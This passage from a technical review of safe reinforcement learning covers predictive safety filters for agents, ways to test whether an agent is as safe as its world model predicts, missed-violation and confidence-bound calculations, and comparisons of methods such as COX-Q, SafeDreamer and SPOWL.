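Later tests with newer models gave mixed results. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with no predictor, agents that could consult one, and agents whose actions a predictor could block. In digital office tasks, blocking raised the safety scores of all four models by 2.7 to 10 points out of 100, but the models had to process 6.3 times as much text. In simulated household tasks, blocking raised the share of tasks completed safely from 20% to 33% for one model and lowered it for the other three. Letting agents consult a predictor had little effect, partly because they seldom did so in the household tasks.

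Zhao and colleagues then altered the predictions to test whether their content mattered. These scores are for one model, Qwen3.5-27B, on the office tasks.

| What the agent and the filter received | Safety score | Completion score |
|---|---|---|
| No predictions | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal predictions | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant text as the explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Inverted predictions | 90.1 | 13.7 |
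| Real results from a test copy of the system | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Inverted predictions gave the highest safety score because an agent that gets almost nothing done breaks few rules, so the safety score is of little use without the completion score. The last row is more troubling for this approach, because trying each action in a copy of the system worked no better than predicting, even though the copy shows the action's real immediate result. This is probably because many violations build up over several actions, and the check covers only one. Looking further ahead could help, but the seven predictors Zhao and colleagues tested generally missed more risks at longer horizons.

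### Shared blind spots and blocked exploration

A common objection is that a filter that uses the same world model as the policy will miss the same errors. Suppose the model predicts that the gap between two pillars is wider than it is, and the policy has learned from simulated rollouts to drive through it. The filter will also predict a clear passage and allow the action, and the robot will hit a pillar.

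The objection holds for violations caused by errors in the model, but many violations have another cause. In the block-lifting test, the filter cut violations from 36% to 20% even though it shared a world model with the policy. The policy had learned to lift the block even when this knocked over the others and incurred a penalty. A filter that ignores reward can correct this kind of trade-off between reward and safety, even when it uses the same world model as the policy.

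Detecting a wrong prediction requires a second source of information, but using a different model does not fully solve the problem. When Zhao and colleagues gave the same agent a predictor built on another language model, blocking actions again improved safety and reduced the number of completed tasks.

Filters can also keep an agent from learning if nobody updates the filter's model with new data. Nakamura and colleagues trained one world model on data from a car that only drove straight or turned left. The resulting filter treated a state as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right, so it would keep the car out of places it could have handled. The car could still explore right turns in open space, where the filter would not intervene, and retraining the model on those turns should widen what the filter allows.

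The policy may also never learn that its rejected actions were unsafe. Recovery RL, an earlier method, credits the proposed action with whatever happens after the fallback takes over. A policy can then learn that driving at a pillar works well, because the fallback always steers it away. RECREG instead gives every rejected action a value of zero, the lowest possible when rewards are never negative, so the policy learns to stop proposing such actions. The policy also learns to avoid harmless actions that the filter wrongly rejects.

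## Testing whether an agent is as safe as its model predicts

An agent that plans, trains or checks its actions with a model will usually look safe inside that model, because the algorithm has already removed behaviour the model predicts to be unsafe. A safety test therefore needs outcomes from the real environment or an independent simulator. Wang and colleagues warn that the method of judging safety also matters, because a learned safety classifier can make errors too.

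### Comparing imagined cost with real cost

The tester freezes the policy and the model, then follows four steps.

1. Run the policy in the real environment, on layouts it did not train on, and record every step.
2. Pick starting states from the recordings, including many near hazards.
3. From each one, let the model imagine the next 15 steps, with the same policy choosing the actions.
4. Compare the predicted cost with the real cost of the 15 recorded steps.

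Suppose the predicted cost averages 0.10 and the real cost 0.24. If the same ratio holds over whole episodes, a policy with a predicted cost of 20 has a real cost of 48, almost twice a budget of 25. To locate the error, the tester can give the cost predictor the real states instead of the imagined ones. If the gap remains, the error comes from the cost predictor, and if it disappears, the error comes from the predicted states. The tester should also compare costs separately on open floor and near hazards, because overestimates in one area can cancel underestimates in the other.

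The cost critic needs its own test because it estimates all costs beyond the fifteenth step. The tester compares the critic's estimate in each state with the discounted real cost that followed. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, ran this check on methods that use critics but no model. In navigation tasks where costs are rare, the critics underestimated cost early in training, and the agents exceeded their cost limit in the same period.

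Planners need a stricter test because they select plans whose cost the model underestimates. Wang and colleagues recommend evaluating the same set of plans from the same starting state in the learned model and in an independent simulator. If the plan the model rates highest is worth 2 points in the simulator and the best safe plan in the set is worth 6, the planner has lost 4 points by trusting the model. The tester also counts the unsafe plans that the model rated as safe. This protocol is not an established standard, and it does not assess safe plans that the planner never proposed.

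### Counting the violations the model missed

A model can predict average cost well and still fail to predict individual collisions. To check for this, the tester finds the model's first warning before each real collision. A warning is a predicted chance of collision above a threshold fixed in advance. Suppose 40 of 400 test episodes end in a collision, and the robot needs six steps to stop. The tester then counts how many of those 40 collisions had a first warning at least six steps ahead.

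| First warning | Collisions | Enough time to stop? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | No |
| 1–5 steps before | 10 | No |
| 6–10 steps before | 14 | Yes |
| 11–15 steps before | 10 | Yes |

The model missed 6 of the 40 collisions, or 15%. If late warnings also count as failures, the figure is 16 of 40, or 40%. Forty collisions are a small sample, so the 95% confidence interval for the 15% miss rate runs from about 6% to 30%.

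A model that warned at every step would miss no collisions, so the tester also has to report false alarms. If the model warned in 54 of the 360 episodes without a collision, its false-alarm rate is 15%.

The agent's caution can distort the missed-violation rate. If the robot in the example braked at every warning, it would avoid the 24 collisions that the model predicted with enough notice, and the model would have missed 6 of the remaining 16. Its missed-violation rate would rise from 15% to 38% even though the model had not changed. The tester should measure the rate in a simulator with the braking switched off. On a physical robot, soft obstacles or near misses can stand in for collisions.

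Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for this count. Most actions in the recordings were safe, so some of the seven predictors that Zhao and colleagues tested had fairly high accuracy even though they missed many of the risky actions. Others were less accurate overall but more consistent at detecting risks further ahead.

### Rare, changed and hidden hazards

Ordinary test episodes may contain too few dangerous situations to reveal a weakness, so the tester can start episodes close to hazards or generate difficult situations. *SAFER* (2026), for example, describes tests of a world-model driving planner in 100 scenarios, first with recorded traffic and then with an opposing vehicle generated to make the drive dangerous.

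Failure rates from such tests need reweighting to estimate how often an agent fails in normal use. If an agent fails in 20% of episodes with a rare hazard and 0.1% of episodes without it, and the hazard appears in 1% of normal episodes, its overall failure rate is $0.01\times20\%+0.99\times0.1\%$, or about 0.3%. Two thirds of those failures come from the rare hazard.

To test the agent under changed conditions, the tester varies one thing at a time, such as friction, load, lighting or the delay before an action takes effect. The most dangerous result is that real cost rises but neither predicted cost nor uncertainty does, as when the slippery floor in an earlier section lowered the disagreement between models.

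Results at one level of difficulty may not carry over to another, even when the agent trains on both. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) compared eight model-free methods on eight tasks, each with three levels of difficulty. One method, which subtracts cost from reward, stayed within the cost limit on seven of the eight tasks at the easiest level but on only two at the hardest.

To test whether the model remembers hidden hazards, the tester lets the camera see a pillar, then blocks the view and checks whether the model still predicts a cost for driving there. Delaying or dropping images tests the same kind of memory. Learning from camera input is difficult even without these additions. On five of the eight tasks in CRAX, no tested method learned a meaningful policy from images, not even one that ignored safety.

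Wang and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for ordinary conditions, natural changes, rare hazards and deliberate attacks. A single average would depend mostly on how many tests of each kind the tester ran.

### Which agent is safer?

The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose each drives 100 test episodes with a cost budget of 25. Agent A has a cost of 0 in 90 episodes and 50 in the other ten, while Agent B has a cost of 8 in every episode. Agent A has the lower average cost, 5 compared with 8, but only Agent A ever exceeds 25 in an episode.

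| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per test episode | 5 | 8 |
| Test episodes over budget | 10 | 0 |
| Test episodes with any unsafe step | 10 | 100 |
| Total cost during training | 40,000 | 15,000 |

Agent A is safer when measured by average cost, but Agent B is safer when measured by episodes over budget. If any unsafe step counts as a violation, Agent A is again much safer. Agent B did much less harm while learning, which matters most if training takes place on a real robot. Average cost is a reasonable measure when the hazards are painted circles on a floor, but the number of episodes with any violation is much more relevant when the robot could collide with people.

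Some recent work reports more than average reward and cost. *SB-TRPO* (2025), for example, also reports a safety probability and flags any method for which it falls below 50%. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises against choosing between trained agents by reward alone, since an agent that earns slightly less reward but commits far fewer violations may be better to deploy.

### What zero violations can prove

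The confidence bound used earlier for imagined rollouts also works for real test episodes. After $n$ independent episodes without a violation, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a violation per episode is

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

Ten safe episodes give an upper bound of 26% on the violation rate, 50 give 5.8%, and 300 give about 1%. For large $n$, the bound after $n$ safe episodes is roughly $3/n$. Showing that violations occur in fewer than one episode in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 safe episodes, or six weeks of continuous driving at two minutes per episode. A single violation in 300 episodes raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

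The calculation assumes that the episodes are independent and resemble those the agent will meet in use. Driving through ten layouts 30 times each doesn't provide 300 independent tests of a failure that depends on the layout. The policy must also stay the same, so retraining it restarts the count. Wang and colleagues call the absence of observed violations "bounded evidence, not a general guarantee".

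Running more episodes also can't show whether the training method works reliably, because another training run may produce a worse policy. Tomilin and colleagues found that the margin of error for the average final score was about 90% of the average with two training runs, 40% with three and 22% with five, and shrank slowly after that. On two tasks, three runs gave a narrower margin than 20 did, because the first three scores happened to be similar. Three runs, a common number in this field, are therefore weak evidence for a ranking.

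### Comparing data use fairly

A count of training steps can leave out much of what a method used, which matters because the usual argument for a model is that it saves real data. Steps may also differ in length. In their navigation tasks, Li and colleagues made each simulated step last 2.5 times as long as in the original benchmark, so a million of their steps cover as much robot time as 2.5 million of the original ones.

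Trial runs to find good settings also use data. If a method needs one million real steps per run and 20 trial runs before its final run, it uses 21 million steps, more than a rival that needs ten million and works with its default settings. Unequal tuning can also decide which method wins. In one CRAX task, changing a single general setting raised the rewards of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, enough to overtake a fourth. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* treats tuning as part of the method and recommends giving each algorithm a comparable chance to do well. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) recommends using separate environments for tuning and for comparing algorithms.

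The count of violations should also include those in earlier data, such as the simulated collisions that *SafeDojo* relied on. On a physical robot, those collisions would have been the most expensive part of the project.

Knowing the cost function also gives an agent an advantage, because it can calculate cost from positions and doesn't need violations to learn what is unsafe. Extra sensor readings and different cost budgets can also give an advantage, and both affect Huang and colleagues' comparison of PIGDreamer with model-free methods.

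Computing time can matter more than data when the environment is a fast simulator. CRAX can simulate around a million steps a second on some tasks with one graphics processor, so needing fewer steps there helps little. It helps most on physical systems, where each step takes time and may cause damage.

The baselines should also match the claim. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that any safe method should produce fewer violations than unconstrained PPO. A convincing comparison would include constrained methods, a safety filter and a controller based on hand-written rules.

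### COX-Q and the case for doing without a model

Many model-based papers compare their data use with PPO's, which discards old data after each update. Off-policy methods reuse old steps and need far fewer new ones, so they are a harder baseline for model-based methods to beat. Li and colleagues' COX-Q is a recent off-policy method that uses no dynamics model.

COX-Q uses five critics for reward and five for cost, each of which predicts a range of possible totals instead of one average. To explore, it moves the action away from the policy's usual choice, in a direction that might earn more reward. If the estimated cost is above the limit, it chooses a direction that should neither raise cost nor reduce reward. If the estimated cost is below the limit, it shortens the move so that the estimate does not exceed the limit. For example, ignoring discounting, if the limit is 10, the estimated cost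 is 7 and each unit of movement adds 2, the action may move by at most 1.5 units. COX-Q also adjusts the largest permitted move according to the cost of recent real steps.

With ten runs per task, COX-Q matched or exceeded the reward of other off-policy methods on five navigation tasks, and its training and test costs ended below the limit. The new exploration rule contributed little there, since reward and cost pulled in opposite directions in fewer than 10% of early steps. It helped more in tasks with a speed limit, where it kept training cost under control. (The paper gives the cost limit for those tasks as 5 in one place and 25 in another.)

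Li and colleagues also trained COX-Q to drive in simulated traffic for 512,000 steps and tested it in 2,000 episodes per scenario. The table compares COX-Q with the on-policy method CPPO-PID and two off-policy methods. Unsafe events are collisions and driving off the road.

| Method | Overtaking: unsafe events in training | Overtaking: test collisions | Overtaking: test timeouts | Intersection: unsafe events in training | Intersection: test collisions |
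|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPO-PID | 3,697 | 331 | 0 | 4,969 | 183 |
| CAL | 1,544 | 186 | 1 | 739 | 23 |
| ORAC | 3,215 | 97 | 887 | 3,589 | 18 |
| COX-Q | 1,665 | 99 | 0 | 1,123 | 12 |

At the intersection, CAL was safer in training and COX-Q was safer in testing, a real example of the reversal described above. The test result is less certain than it looks, because a gap at least as large as 12 against 23 would occur about 9% of the time if the two policies were equally safe, and each method had only one training run. In the overtaking task, ORAC collided about as rarely as COX-Q but ran out of time in 887 of the 2,000 episodes.

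These results weaken the claim that safe learning needs a model to be efficient. Half a million steps is within the range that model-based papers report, though their tasks differ. But COX-Q still caused 1,123 unsafe events at the intersection during training. Each step lasts a quarter of a second, so that is about one every two minutes of driving. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't control cost well while its critics are unreliable, especially early on, and suggest combining it with a model-based method such as SafeDreamer.

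### Independent comparisons

Neither Li and colleagues nor Tomilin and colleagues tested model-based methods, so their studies don't settle whether a model helps. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*. They reran SafeDreamer alongside model-free methods and tested SPOWL, their own model-based method, which switches between a three-step planner and a trained policy. All the methods received sensor readings instead of images and trained for five million steps. The next table averages the results over five Safety-Gymnasium tasks with the Point and Car robots. CVPO is off-policy, and the numbers in brackets are cost budgets.

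| Method | Final reward | Final cost per episode | Total cost in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOWL | 20.1 | 2.9 | 90,000 |
| SafeDreamer | 7.3 | 3.6 | 74,000 |
| CVPO (25) | 11.6 | 31.9 | 158,000 |
| PPO-Lagrangian (25) | 8.6 | 28.3 | 194,000 |
| PPO-Lagrangian (2) | 3.1 | 26.8 | 135,000 |

Every method trained for the same number of steps, so this is decent evidence that a world model can reduce harm in ways other than shortening training. SafeDreamer accumulated about half as much cost in training as CVPO. A looser budget doesn't fully explain the gap, because PPO-Lagrangian still ended at 26.8 with a budget of 2. However, SafeDreamer's total training cost of 74,000 is still far from zero.

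The rerun supports SafeDreamer's reputation for low cost more than its reputation for high reward. SafeDreamer earned almost no reward on the button task and failed to learn with the four-legged robots. The failure with the Ant was technical, because SafeDreamer needs episodes longer than 16 steps and the Ant's can end sooner. Latyshev and colleagues were also promoting a rival method, and SafeDreamer's main published results use images. A comparison would be much more convincing if it included COX-Q, tuned every method equally and came from a group with no method of its own.

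### Does better prediction make agents safer?

The October 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues, which covers 163 works, found that safety can't be inferred from predictive accuracy alone. It separates evidence into four levels: predictions, choice of plans, executed behaviour, and long-term operation with monitoring and updates. Good results at one level don't guarantee good results at the next. Many studies show a failure in the predictions or the choice of plan, but fewer examine how it affected what the agent did.

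The survey cites mixed evidence on whether better predictions lead to better control. The calibration method of Malik and colleagues improved planning, but another study found that more accurate one-step predictions do not necessarily improve control. Neither result measures harm directly. None of the evaluation resources that Wang and colleagues examined uses a single definition of a hazard to connect the accuracy of the internal state, the ranking of alternative plans, physical harm and timely intervention.

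The survey found a lack of evidence, which doesn't show that prediction quality is unimportant. It covers a structured selection of the literature rather than all of it, and it doesn't estimate how strongly prediction quality and safety are related. To fill the gap, Wang and colleagues ask researchers to record the whole chain from observation and prediction to the chosen action and its outcome. A tester could then see whether a prediction error changed a decision.

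Even a good prediction is of little use if the agent responds to it badly. Zhao and colleagues measured how agents responded when they could consult a predictor during office tasks. The agents changed their action after 88% to 95% of consultations, depending on the language model. In a separate count, safety improved in at most 20% of the cases scored for it.

### Warning signs

The table lists common warning signs, with a likely cause and a next check for each.

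| Warning sign | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Real cost is well above imagined cost | Wrong predicted states, or a cost predictor or critic that is too optimistic | Give the cost predictor real states, and test the critic separately |
| Average costs match, but collisions come without warning | Errors cancel out, or the data contain too few hazards | Count missed violations near hazards |
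| Warnings come too late to stop | The horizon is too short, or the predictor recognises only contact | Compare warning times with stopping times |
| Real errors rise in new conditions, but uncertainty does not | The models share a blind spot | Compare each prediction with the next observation |
| Cost and reward are both very low | The agent avoids the task | Count completed tasks and timeouts |
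| Average cost is low, but a few episodes go far over budget | A rare layout or hazard defeats the agent | Replay the worst episodes and vary them |
| Final cost is low, but training cost is high | The agent learned safety from many violations | Add up all violations, including those in tuning and earlier data |
| The ranking changes between runs or settings | Too few runs, or unequal tuning | Use at least five runs and equal tuning |
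| No violations at all | A safe agent, or too few tests | Calculate the upper bound, then test rare hazards |
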